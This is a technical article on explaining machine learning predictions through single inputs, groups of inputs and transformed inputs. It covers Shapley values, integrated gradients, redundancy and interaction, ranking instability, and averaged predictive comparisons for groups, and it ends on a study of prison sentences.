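# Explaining machine learning models by groups of inputs and functions of inputs

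## What does it mean to explain a prediction by its inputs?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by assigning a number to each input. For instance, a bank that refuses a loan can use one to estimate how much the applicant's income and age each moved the model's score. Most of these methods score one input at a time, which works tolerably for a table with ten columns but badly for an image, where each input is a pixel and a single pixel means little to people. Researchers have therefore developed methods that treat several inputs as one unit, such as all the pixels of a dog's ear, and others that explain the output using a quantity computed from the inputs, such as their average.

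### The model as a function

Explaining a prediction by its inputs starts with a trained model, treated as a function f that takes a list of inputs, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a number f(x). Each input is one number or category, such as a pixel's brightness or a person's age. If the model is a classifier, which sorts cases into classes, f(x) is the score or probability of one chosen class, so a network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object gives 1,000 such functions. The function f doesn't specify how the model computes its output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires that two networks with equal outputs for every x get identical attributions, even if they are built differently.

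A small regression will serve as one running example. Gelman and Pardoe, in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, describe a logistic regression, a model that returns a probability, of some outcome on a person's age and sex. Written out, it is

f(age, sex) = L(b₀ + b₁·age + b₂·sex + b₃·age·sex + b₄·age²)

where L squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The columns of such a formula are its predictors. There are five of them here, counting the constant, but only two inputs, and the difference matters as soon as somebody asks what age does. The coefficient b₁ is no answer, since nobody can grow a year older while the square of their age stays put. With sex coded as 0 or 1, going from 40 to 41 changes the sum inside L by b₁ + b₃·sex + 81·b₄, because 41² − 40² = 81. Going from 20 to 21 changes it by b₁ + b₃·sex + 41·b₄. To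 learn the effect of an input one has to evaluate f as a whole.

The other running example is an image classifier. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and a colour image of that size has 30,000, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

An attribution is a number that measures how much an input contributed to one prediction, for example how much one patient's blood pressure added to her predicted risk. An importance measures how much an input matters over a whole dataset, either to the model's predictions or to their accuracy. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) calls these two levels prediction-level and dataset-level interpretation, and they are also commonly called "local" and "global". The vocabulary is loose, and the same paper uses "importance scores" at both levels. It points out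 that scores for single predictions can be much more informative, because in a nonlinear model an input may matter greatly for one case and hardly at all for another.

Measuring an input's importance to a model's predictions can give an entirely different result from measuring its importance to the model's accuracy. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 inputs of pure noise and a target unrelated to any of them, then fitted a boosted-tree model (many small decision trees added together) to a small sample. The model overfitted, picking up chance patterns. Importance computed from changes in the predictions revealed which inputs the model relied on. Importance computed from accuracy on fresh data showed that every input was irrelevant, since none of them helped to predict the target. Both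 results are correct, but they serve different purposes. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses sex needs the importance for predictions, while a scientist looking for what predicts a disease needs the importance for accuracy.

### Gradients, removals and comparisons

The gradient of f at x gives, for each input, the rate at which f changes when that input changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank the pixels of an image. They reasoned from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. One backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel. For colour images, they took the largest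 absolute value across the three channels at each pixel and displayed the result as a "saliency map".

Textbooks still teach the method. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". This overstates what a gradient shows, which is only how the output responds to small changes near x. In a one-input counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

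Removing an input means estimating what the model's output would have been without it. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 existing methods based on removal. Three choices define each method: how it removes inputs, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results as scores. The scores are called attributions if the method measures one prediction, and importances if it measures the error over a dataset.

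It is hard to decide how to remove an input, because f needs a value for each of its n inputs. The simplest approach is to use a baseline, a set of reference values x′ = (x′₁, …, x′ₙ). To remove x₃, one evaluates f with x′₃ in its place. Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by arguing that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. For object recognition, they propose an all-black image as the baseline, on which the prediction is neutral. Other methods draw the replacement values from data, and the scores can depend heavily on the choice of replacement values.

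The baseline also determines which inputs the explanation covers. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) consider a rejected loan applicant. Learning that her age counted against her doesn't help her much. If the baseline contains her own age, age gets no credit or blame, and the explanation covers only what she could change.

A predictive comparison is the difference f(u₂, v) − f(u₁, v), the change in the prediction when the input of interest goes from u₁ to u₂ and the other inputs stay fixed at v. Gelman and Pardoe divide it by u₂ − u₁ to get a change per unit. Computing it doesn't require defining what it means for an input to be absent. Comparisons work for categories such as sex, where a derivative may not exist, and for steps of any size. In one of Gelman and Pardoe's examples, raising an input from 0 to 1 increases the predicted probability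 by about 0.2, while the gradient at 0 is only about 0.1, because the curve steepens between the two values. The result generally depends on v. In another example, switching a yes-or-no input raises the probability from 0.36 to 0.60 when the other input is in the middle of its range, but from about 0.02 to 0.05 when it is near the end. Gelman and Pardoe call the comparison "predictive" because it summarises the model and does not necessarily estimate a causal effect.

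Removing an input by setting it to a fixed baseline is arithmetically also a comparison between the baseline value and the actual one. Calling it removal adds the claim that the baseline value represents the input's absence. That claim is easier to defend for a count of previous arrests than for a pixel, because black is a brightness like any other.

### The Shapley value

When inputs interact, the effects of removing each one separately may not add up to the difference being explained. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with (1, 1) as the case to explain and (0, 0) as the baseline. The output is 1 for the case and 0 for the baseline, so the difference to explain is 1. Removing either input alone, by setting it to 0, lowers the output from 1 to 0. This method credits each input with 1, for a total of 2. If we instead start from the baseline and set just one input to 1, the output stays at 0, so each input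 is credited with 0.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, averages over such starting points. One puts in the inputs one at a time, in some order, and credits each with the change in output at the moment it enters. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders. Here there are two:

- x₁ enters, then x₂. The output goes from 0 to 0 to 1, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.
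- x₂ enters, then x₁. The output goes from 0 to 0 to 1, so x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 1.

Each input's average is (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, and the two averages add up to the difference of 1. For a product of three inputs, at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, each input gets 1/3.

For the general formula, let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The attribution to input i is then

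φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs both fractions equal 1/2, which reproduces the result above.

Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. It is the only rule under which the attributions add up to the total, an input that never alters v gets zero, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, and the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) grouped six earlier attribution methods into one class and proposed Shapley values, under the name SHAP, as the measure that they approximate. But the theorem concerns v, and a model supplies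 only f, so someone still has to decide what v(S) is when inputs are missing. Sundararajan and Najmi show that researchers have done this in several ways, with very different results, and argue that uniqueness therefore settles little until v is chosen. They favour the baseline version above, which *Explaining Risks* (2025) has since adopted for financial models.

The Shapley value is impractical to compute exactly for an image with 10,000 inputs, because the inputs have 10,000! possible orders and even one order takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which takes 20 to 300 calls to the network. The method moves all inputs together along a straight line from the baseline to their actual values, averages each input's gradient along the line, and multiplies that average by the change in the input. For x₁x₂, it gives each input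 1/2, as the Shapley value does. The two methods differ for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

### Correlation and interaction

Two inputs are correlated when their values tend to move together in the data, whatever a model does with them. Two inputs interact when the effect of changing one on the model's output depends on the value of the other, so the output is not the sum of a function of one and a function of the other. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) illustrates both with house prices. Longitude and latitude interact because each is of little use alone, but together they are very useful because they fix the location.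 Closeness to the ocean is useful alone but nearly redundant once longitude and latitude are known, because of correlation or, more broadly, statistical dependence.

The literature often blurs the distinction between interaction in a model and dependence in the data. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define interactions as "the contextual dependence between features", although "dependence" between inputs usually means a relation in the data. Either can occur without the other. A model that adds height and weight has no interaction, however closely the two are related in a population. Molnar and colleagues built an example of interaction without dependence. Its three inputs are independent, and the outcome is 3x₁ − 6x₂, plus 12x₂ whenever x₃ is at least zero, plus noise. The slope in x₂ is −6 for half the cases and +6 for the other half, so x₂ appears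 to have almost no effect when averaged over the data.

Scores can also hide an interaction and a correlation between inputs at the same time. König and colleagues compare the outcome x₁ + x₂, with uncorrelated inputs, to the outcome x₁ + x₂ + √6·x₁x₂, with inputs whose correlation is 0.5. In both cases, each input alone accounts for exactly half of the outcome's variance, and the pair accounts for all of it. In the second case, the extra predictive power from the interaction cancels the redundancy from the correlation, so nobody could distinguish the two cases using these figures.

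Whether a model's inputs interact depends on the scale of its output. In the yes-or-no example above, the switch adds a constant amount before L turns the sum into a probability, so the inputs interact in the probability but not in the sum. An interaction can also be invisible in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x₁x₂ on a dataset in which half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The product equals x₁ in all of these cases, and the interaction appears only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. König and colleagues therefore measure the size of an interaction relative to both f and the distribution of the data.

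### Groups and transformed inputs

A group is a set of inputs that an explanation changes, removes or scores together. The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* describes dividing a photograph of a dog into a three-by-three grid, setting the pixels of one cell to zero, and running the classifier again. Masking the top-centre cell lowers the classifier's confidence from 95% to 67%, the largest drop of the nine. The test measures the 28-point drop for the whole cell, not how much each pixel contributes to it. For tabular data, Molnar and colleagues cite PhoneStudy, a dataset that links smartphone use to personality through 1,821 inputs, which researchers sorted into groups such as app usage and music consumption. Grouping can remove the need to divide credit between inputs. If x₁ and x₂ form one group in the product above, the group gets the whole 1, though separate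 groups can interact just as single inputs do.

A transformed input is a function of one or more raw inputs, such as a mean, a ratio or the strength of a striped pattern of a given width. A familiar example from tabular data is body mass index, weight divided by the square of height. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study of arctic satellite images, where ice and cloud look much alike. The researchers computed three simple features from the images, with advice from climate scientists, and a simple classifier using these features accurately separated cloud from ice.

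Whether a quantity counts as a transformed input depends on what the model receives. Body mass index is an ordinary input in the diabetes data that Sundararajan and Najmi use to test their methods, because it is one of the ten columns. It would be a transformed input for a model that received weight and height separately. The model does not have to compute the transformed quantity. Age squared is a predictor because the regression has a column for it, but an image classifier receives pixels and may not represent mean brightness internally. We can still ask how the classifier's prediction would change if mean brightness rose, as long as we also specify which pixels get brighter.

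## Why do explanations of single pixels fail?

Scores for single pixels fail for four reasons. Two of them, redundancy and conjunction, come from the way a model combines its inputs, and can affect even a table with two columns. The other two come from the pixels themselves, because an image has thousands of them (scale) and none has a fixed meaning (position).

### Redundancy and conjunction

Inputs are redundant in a model if any one of them is enough to produce the output. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) outputs 1 at (1, 1). Replacing either input with its baseline value of 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. A method that removes one input at a time therefore scores both inputs 0, even though together they account for the entire output. An image classifier would behave like this if it could recognise a dog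 from either ear.

The output of a conjunction depends on all the inputs being present. The simplest case is the product x₁x₂ from the previous section, whose removal effects sum to twice the output. For a product of n inputs at (1, …, 1), the removal effects sum to n times the output.

Other ways of scoring single inputs don't fully solve the problem. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write many of these methods in one form. Each score is a weighted sum of the values v(S), the outputs with only the inputs in S left in place, and the methods differ in their weights. Leave-one-out scores compare the full input with the input minus one element. The Banzhaf value averages an input's added contribution over all sets of the other inputs, counting each set equally, while the Shapley value uses weights that depend on the size of the set. A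 method called RISE averages the output over all sets that include the input. For three small models at (1, 1), each input gets these scores:

| Score | max(x₁, x₂) | x₁x₂ | (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean when included (RISE) | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| *Effect of removing both* | *1* | *1* | *1* |

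The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same for all three models, although removing one input has no effect in the first, removes the whole output in the second and removes half of it in the third. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the models but add up to the total effect only in the third. RISE also distinguishes them, but its scores are average outputs, not contributions. For f = x₁, RISE would still give x₂ a score of 1/2. These problems arise because two inputs allow three changes (adding x₁, adding x₂ and adding both), and two scores can't describe three unrelated changes. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ − 1 changes and n scores.

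Redundancy can also come from the data. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so one can often be predicted from another. This affects explanations that use conditional replacement, which fills in removed inputs with values that are plausible given the remaining inputs. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and the model is f = x₁. Removing only x₁ doesn't change the output, because its value can be recovered from x₂. The Shapley value therefore gives x₂ half the credit, although the model doesn't use it. If removed inputs were replaced with a fixed baseline instead, x₁ would get all the credit.

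### Scale and position

A single pixel among thousands rarely affects a prediction much. If a model averaged the brightness of 10,000 pixels, turning one pixel from white to black would change the output by 0.0001. Masking one cell of the dog photograph caused a 28-point drop, but that cell contains many pixels. If the photograph measured 100 by 100 pixels, the cell would contain about 1,100 of them, and splitting the drop equally would give each pixel about 0.025 of a point.

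We can make a more general argument with an assumption that Lin and colleagues use to study the stability of attributions, which is that the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs, for some constant L. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing one pixel moves the image by a distance of at most 1, and changing k pixels moves it by at most √k. For a grey image of 10,000 pixels, the limit on the effect of one pixel is therefore a hundredth of the limit for the whole image. But L may be large in a deep network, so a single pixel could still change the output a great deal.

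Scores computed for separate pixels need not add up to the effect of removing the whole region they cover. This matters because people usually view pixel scores as a heat map and read it by region, taking a bright patch over a dog's ear as a sign that the ear matters. If the ear's pixels are redundant, removing any one of them may barely change the model's output, so their leave-one-out scores could all be near zero even though the ear as a whole is decisive.

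Averaging pixel scores over a dataset can hide how a model works, because the same position can show different things in different images. The age column of a table contains an age in every row, but the pixel in row 50 and column 50 may show a dog's eye in one photograph and the sky in the next. Suppose that every image is black except for one white pixel at a random place, and that the model returns the brightness of the brightest pixel. In any one image, the white pixel gets an attribution of 1 and all the others get 0, which is a good explanation. If each image has 10,000 pixels, averaging over many images gives every pixel an importance of about 0.0001, and this uniform map shows nothing about how the model works.

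Alignment removes this difficulty. If every image is a scan fitted to the same anatomical template, or a face cropped so that the eyes are always in the same place, a given pixel shows roughly the same thing in every image, so an average is meaningful.

### A lower bound for single-input scores

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that applies to every possible choice of single-input scores, including any designed to avoid the problems of redundancy and conjunction. It studies networks whose prediction is a sum of contributions, each attributed to one group of inputs, and then builds a network that learns its own groups.

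Their measure is the insertion error. Let x_S be the input x with everything outside the set S set to zero, and let each group Gᵢ have a score αᵢ. Then

InsErr(S) = | f(x_S) − f(0) − Σ αᵢ |

where the sum runs over the groups that lie entirely inside S. The error is the gap between the actual effect of putting the inputs in S into a blank input and the effect that the scores predict. The total insertion error adds up these gaps over all 2ⁿ sets S. For single-input scores, each group has one member.

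The smallest case of the theorem is p = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the output is 2. The table shows the true effect of each insertion, then the effects predicted by three explanations: single-input scores of (0, 1, 0), the Shapley values (1/2, 1, 1/2), and a score of 1 for each of the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}.

| Inputs inserted | True effect | (0, 1, 0) | Shapley | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
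| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *Total error* | | *2* | *4* | *0* |

No single-input scores do better than (0, 1, 0). Inserting input 2 alone has no effect, and neither does inserting inputs 1 and 3 together, but inserting all three raises the output by 2. The prediction for all three is the score of input 2 plus the scores of inputs 1 and 3, so the errors on these three insertions sum to at least 2 for any scores. The scores (0, 1, 0) reach that minimum and have no error on any other insertion.

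The scores with the lowest total error are not obviously the best explanation. They give inputs 1 and 3 no credit and add up to only 1, half the output. The Shapley values add up to the full output of 2, but their total error is 4, the same as if every input had a score of zero.

Theorem 2.3 generalises the example to n inputs, each 0 or 1, divided into three sets A, B and C of equal size. The function p is the product of all inputs in A and B plus the product of all inputs in B and C. By the theorem, the total insertion error of any single-input scores is at least a number D. Finding the scores with the least total error is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Any valid solution of its dual problem gives a lower bound on that error. D is such a bound, and the argument about three insertions above is a dual solution for n = 3.

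The theorem doesn't include a formula for D. You et al. computed the bound numerically for up to 20 inputs, fitted an exponential curve and conjectured that the bound grows exponentially. This growth is less damaging than it sounds, because the average error per set can still be very small. If every input gets a score of zero, the total error is exactly 2 × 2^(n/3), since p is nonzero only when S contains all of A and B or all of B and C. The number of sets S grows much faster, as 2ⁿ. With 18 inputs, the least total error is at most 128 over 262,144 sets, which is less than 0.0005 per set. The error is this small because almost every insertion has no effect, which scores of zero predict correctly.

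The corresponding result for deletion is stronger. Deletion error compares the drop in output when a set S of inputs is removed with the summed scores of all groups that have a member in S. For a product of n inputs at (1, …, 1), removing any input reduces the output to 0, so the scores in every non-empty set would have to sum to 1 for the error to be zero, which is impossible for two or more inputs. The curve that You and colleagues fitted puts the lowest possible total deletion error for 20 inputs at about 185,000, or roughly 0.18 per set for an output of 1. For the same product, scores of zero give a total insertion error of only 1, but a deletion error of 1 on every non-empty set.

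Groups solve both problems. According to Theorem 2.4, a polynomial whose terms involve m distinct sets of inputs needs at most m groups for zero insertion error and zero deletion error. Each group consists of the inputs in one such set, and its score is the value of the corresponding terms at x. This works because a product is zero unless all its inputs are present.

However, the number of groups can be very large. On inputs of 0 and 1, max(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so it takes three overlapping groups: {1} and {2} with scores of 1, and {1, 2} with a score of −1. A single group {1, 2} with a score of 1 would correctly predict the effect of removing both inputs but not the effect of inserting one. For the maximum of n inputs, zero insertion error requires all 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, because inserting single inputs fixes their scores, inserting pairs then fixes the scores of pairs, and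 the same holds for each larger group. Ten redundant inputs would therefore need 1,023 groups, whereas the theorem explains conjunctions exactly with few groups. The theorem also assumes that one already knows the polynomial.

The lower bound is a result about interactions between inputs, although You et al. describe it as one about correlated features. The proof evaluates a fixed polynomial at (1, …, 1), and the error comes from the polynomial's products, which are interactions. Neither the theorem nor its proof involves a data distribution, so the error would be the same if the inputs were independent. Conversely, single-input scores for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ have zero insertion error, however strongly the inputs are correlated.

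They also conclude that networks built from single inputs can't perform well on such data, which doesn't follow. Their definition lets the weight on each input depend on the whole of x, so the contributions can add up to exactly the right prediction, as the Shapley values do above. The bound limits how well the scores predict the effects of insertions. It also counts every set S equally, so sets containing about half the inputs dominate the total. Someone who mainly cares about the effect of covering one region would weight the sets differently.

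### Rankings of correlated inputs

Correlation causes a problem of its own, which appears when the same model is trained again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, claim that no ranking of collinear inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Collinear here means strongly correlated, like a person's height in a table that also lists leg length. The three properties have precise definitions:

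- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places input j above input k whenever j has the greater importance in that model.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it places one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which is that for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, j is more important in one model and k is more important in another. A complete ranking has to rank one of the two above the other, say j above k. If the ranking is also stable, it keeps this order for all models. But k is more important in one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

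The authors verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs, though they acknowledge in an appendix that a constant ranking trivially cannot agree with models that disagree. The theorem applies in practice only if its premise holds. They argue that it does when the two inputs play symmetric roles in the data and swapping them turns any model in the class into another model in the class. Random training should then favour each input half the time. They note that they give only an informal argument for one step, that the two importances are almost never exactly equal.

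The swapping condition is doubtful for images. Caraker and colleagues say that neural networks satisfy it because one can permute the input neurons. This is true of a fully connected network. But a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so swapping two distant pixels generally produces a function that no network of that design can compute. Retraining may well reorder the pixels anyway, but the symmetry argument doesn't prove it.

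Similar importance seems to make models disagree about the ranking of two inputs at least as much as correlation does. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset and measured the flip rate, roughly how often two models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders. The flip rate was 48%, close to chance, for "worst perimeter" and "worst area", which have a correlation of 0.98. It was 2% for "mean area" and "mean concave points", which have a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importances. In a test on simulated time series, pairs of inputs derived from the same series flipped less often on average (9%) than pairs from unrelated series (14%). The symmetry argument would apply just as well to two independent inputs of equal importance.

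Correlation makes small differences in importance harder to detect. In one simulation, the effects of two inputs differed by 0.2, and the flip rate was zero at correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, 19% at 0.8 and 48% at 0.9. The threshold is uncertain because there were no flips in a second simulation in the same preprint, with the same difference and a correlation of 0.9. Some of the reported instability comes from the evaluation. On the breast cancer data, 37% of pairs had a flip rate above 10% when each model had its own test set, compared with 23% when all models shared one.

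The theorem doesn't cover several common situations. A bank that wants to explain the one model it uses doesn't need a ranking that holds for models it never deployed. If a training procedure always returns the same model, there is no second model whose ranking could conflict with the first. If the procedure has a built-in preference between the inputs, its models may all rank them the same way. The theorem also doesn't apply to rankings with ties, since these are by definition not complete.

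Caraker and colleagues also recommend ties. They propose training about 25 models, averaging each input's importance across them, and treating inputs as tied when the averages don't differ significantly. For a correlated group, they suggest reporting the group's total importance and stating that the order within it is arbitrary. In simulated data with four independent groups of five inputs, 48% of comparisons within groups flipped at a correlation of 0.9, but fewer than 2% of comparisons between groups did.

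This supports grouping correlated inputs, but the between-group figure compares individual inputs from different groups, not group totals. The preprint recommends calling the total stable, but elsewhere notes that a group's share of the output varies between models. The total is also flawed because it adds up average absolute scores. If one input always contributes +0.5 and its neighbour −0.5, the total is 1 although their joint contribution is zero.

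Pixels are a difficult case for the method. The simulations assume that inputs fall into separate groups, but the correlation between pixels fades gradually with distance. On 64-pixel images of handwritten zeros and ones, many pixels had almost no importance, and the statistic used to detect unstable pairs had a correlation of only −0.42 with the flip rate. On the nine other datasets with unstable pairs, that correlation was above 0.8 in absolute value.

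### When single-input scores are enough

Single-input scores work well when the model is additive and the inputs are independent. An additive model has the form f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), where each gᵢ may be nonlinear. Replacing xᵢ with its baseline x′ᵢ lowers the output by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(x′ᵢ), whatever the other inputs are. The leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf scores of xᵢ all equal this amount, and each method's scores add up to the difference being explained. With a baseline of zeros, their insertion error is zero for every set S.

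When removal uses conditional replacement, which fills in the removed input based on the remaining ones, the scores depend on whether the inputs are independent. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and the two inputs are always equal. Removing either one alone has no effect, because its value can be recovered from the other. If the inputs are independent, the value can't be recovered this way, and each score correctly reflects that input's contribution.

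Molnar and colleagues recommend trying simple models first, including generalised additive models, which fit a smooth curve for each input and contain only the interactions the analyst specifies. The loss of accuracy may be small. They cite a study in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a large collection of datasets, and another in which random forests, boosting and neural networks did no better than logistic regression at predicting abnormal fetal growth. It would be hard to argue the same for photographs, because the brightness of one pixel gives almost no information about the object unless it is combined with the brightness of neighbouring pixels.

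A model can also be additive across groups without being additive across inputs. For example, in the function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the effects of the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} add up exactly, but single-input scores have to split each product's effect between its two inputs.

Comparing a model's outputs before and after changing one input correctly answers a question about that input, even if the model has many interactions. To find out whether a loan applicant's score would change if only the recorded sex were different, an auditor can change that entry and run the model again. The answer applies to that applicant and doesn't require dividing credit among the other inputs.

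## How is the effect of changing several inputs at once defined?

An auditor can change several entries of a loan application as easily as one, since a model accepts any list of inputs. The results are harder to summarise, because a single numerical input can only go up or down, whereas in a group some inputs can rise while others fall, and by different amounts.

### Average comparisons for one input

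A predictive comparison, as defined earlier, moves one input from a to b while the other inputs stay at v. Gelman and Pardoe average it over the start and end values, over the other inputs and over simulated draws of the model's parameters, which represent uncertainty about the fitted model. Leaving the parameters aside, the average change per unit is

Δ = E[ f(b, v) − f(a, v) ] / E[ b − a ]

To compute it, one draws v from the data, draws two of the input values that occur with that v, and calls the smaller a and the larger b. Without this ordering, each pair would also count in the other direction, and both averages would be zero.

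Because the division comes after the averaging, long steps count for more than short ones. Suppose f(u) = u² and u is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3. The three possible increases in u change f by 1, 9 and 8, over steps of 1, 3 and 2, so Δ = 18/6 = 3. Averaging the three slopes instead would give (1 + 3 + 4)/3, or about 2.67. Gelman and Pardoe prefer to weight by step length because slopes estimated over very short steps can be unstable.

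A single comparison with the other inputs at their means takes less computation. Gelman and Pardoe use two hypothetical logistic regressions, each with a yes-or-no input and one other input v, to show how this summary can mislead. The first is the example from earlier, where switching the yes-or-no input has a much larger effect in the middle of v's range than near the ends. The values of v cluster near the ends, so the average comparison is 0.03, but their mean falls in the middle, where the comparison is 0.24. In the second example, the comparison at the mean of v is 0.03 because the mean lies near the flat end of the curve, but the average comparison is 0.11 because many cases lie on the steep part.

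The gap is often much smaller. *Counterfactual comparisons*, a textbook chapter that accompanies the marginaleffects software, analyses an experiment that paid some participants to learn their HIV test result. In a logistic regression on 2,825 participants, the incentive raises the predicted probability of learning the result by 45.2 percentage points on average, and by 46.6 points for a participant with average characteristics. According to *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), researchers increasingly prefer the average effect, although it takes a calculation for every case instead of one.

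Even a comparison for one input can change several columns of a regression, as one more year of age did in the earlier model of age and sex. An input has to change everywhere it appears, so the model has only two comparisons, one for age and one for sex, although it has five predictors. Software that computes comparisons therefore needs the model as a function of the raw inputs, not just a table of columns.

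The person's age determines how far each column that contains age moves, but separate inputs have no shared number that determines how they should move as a group.

### From one input to a group

Gelman and Pardoe define comparisons for one input at a time. The extension to a group is derived from their formula but is not in their paper. Here u is a vector of the values of all inputs in the group, and a and b are its start and end values. The difference f(b, v) − f(a, v) is still defined, but b − a is now a vector, so we can't divide by it. The rule of counting only increases also fails, because if income rises while age falls, neither a nor b is larger than the other.

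One way to define the effect is to choose start and end values for the inputs and report the difference in output, without dividing by the size of the change. Another is to choose a direction and a distance, and apply that step to every case. If f = 2x₁ − 2x₂ and the group contains both inputs, raising both by 1 leaves the output unchanged because the two effects cancel, while raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 raises it by 4. Both results are correct, so "the effect of the group" has no meaning until someone specifies the change. The direction also depends on the units. For example, adding 1 to both age and weight is a different change when weight is in grams instead of kilograms.

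The root mean square change in output can be defined without choosing a direction of change for the inputs. One draws pairs of cases at random, computes the change in output from one to the other with v fixed, and takes the square root of the average squared change. Gelman and Pardoe use this for inputs with unordered categories, such as red, yellow and blue, where no change counts as an increase. It also applies directly to a group of categorical inputs, because one can recode the group as a single input. For example, two yes-or-no inputs make one input with four categories. Using it for numerical inputs extends the derivation by one step.

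In the example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and that their correlation is ρ. Between two random cases, the change in x₁ − x₂ has variance 4(1 − ρ), so the root mean square change in f is 4√(1 − ρ). This equals 4 for independent inputs and about 1.26 at a correlation of 0.9. The drop comes from the data, since the model is the same. At a correlation of 0.9, raising x₁ by 1 while lowering x₂ by 1 shifts their difference by about 4.5 standard deviations. The model's output would change by 4, but hardly any two cases in the data differ that much in x₁ − x₂.

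The table compares the root mean square for the group with the one for x₁ alone, which is computed by holding x₂ fixed and drawing values of x₁ that are plausible given x₂. The calculations assume normal distributions.

| Model | Correlation | x₁ alone | Both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 0 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 0.9 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 0 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.9 | 1.23 | 5.51 |

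By symmetry, the figures for x₂ alone are the same as those for x₁. At a correlation of 0.9, the single-input figures are identical for the two models, but the joint figure is more than four times as large for the sum as for the difference. Neither model contains an interaction. The joint figures differ because the correlated inputs tend to rise and fall together, so their effects reinforce each other in the sum and cancel in the difference.

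The root mean square has no sign and is not a change per unit. It also depends on the order of averaging and squaring, and Gelman and Pardoe use the two orders inconsistently. Their definition averages the difference between two categories over all people and then squares it, while their estimator squares each person's difference before averaging. Suppose two categories are equally common, and switching from the first to the second raises the prediction by 0.3 for half the people in each category and lowers it by 0.3 for the rest. The definition would give 0. With equal weights, the estimator would give about 0.21 rather than 0.3 because it also counts each person's own category, where the difference is zero. *Total Marginal Effects* describes an alternative that Mize and Han proposed in 2025, the mean of the absolute differences between categories. It would also be 0 here because it averages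 over people first.

### Switching county in a study of prison sentences

Gelman and Pardoe apply the root mean square to data on 8,446 people convicted of felonies in 39 large US counties in May 1998. A logistic regression predicts whether each person went to prison or received a lighter sentence, such as time in jail. The model has 12 inputs that describe the person and the case, six that describe the county, and a county label that allows the coefficients to vary between counties.

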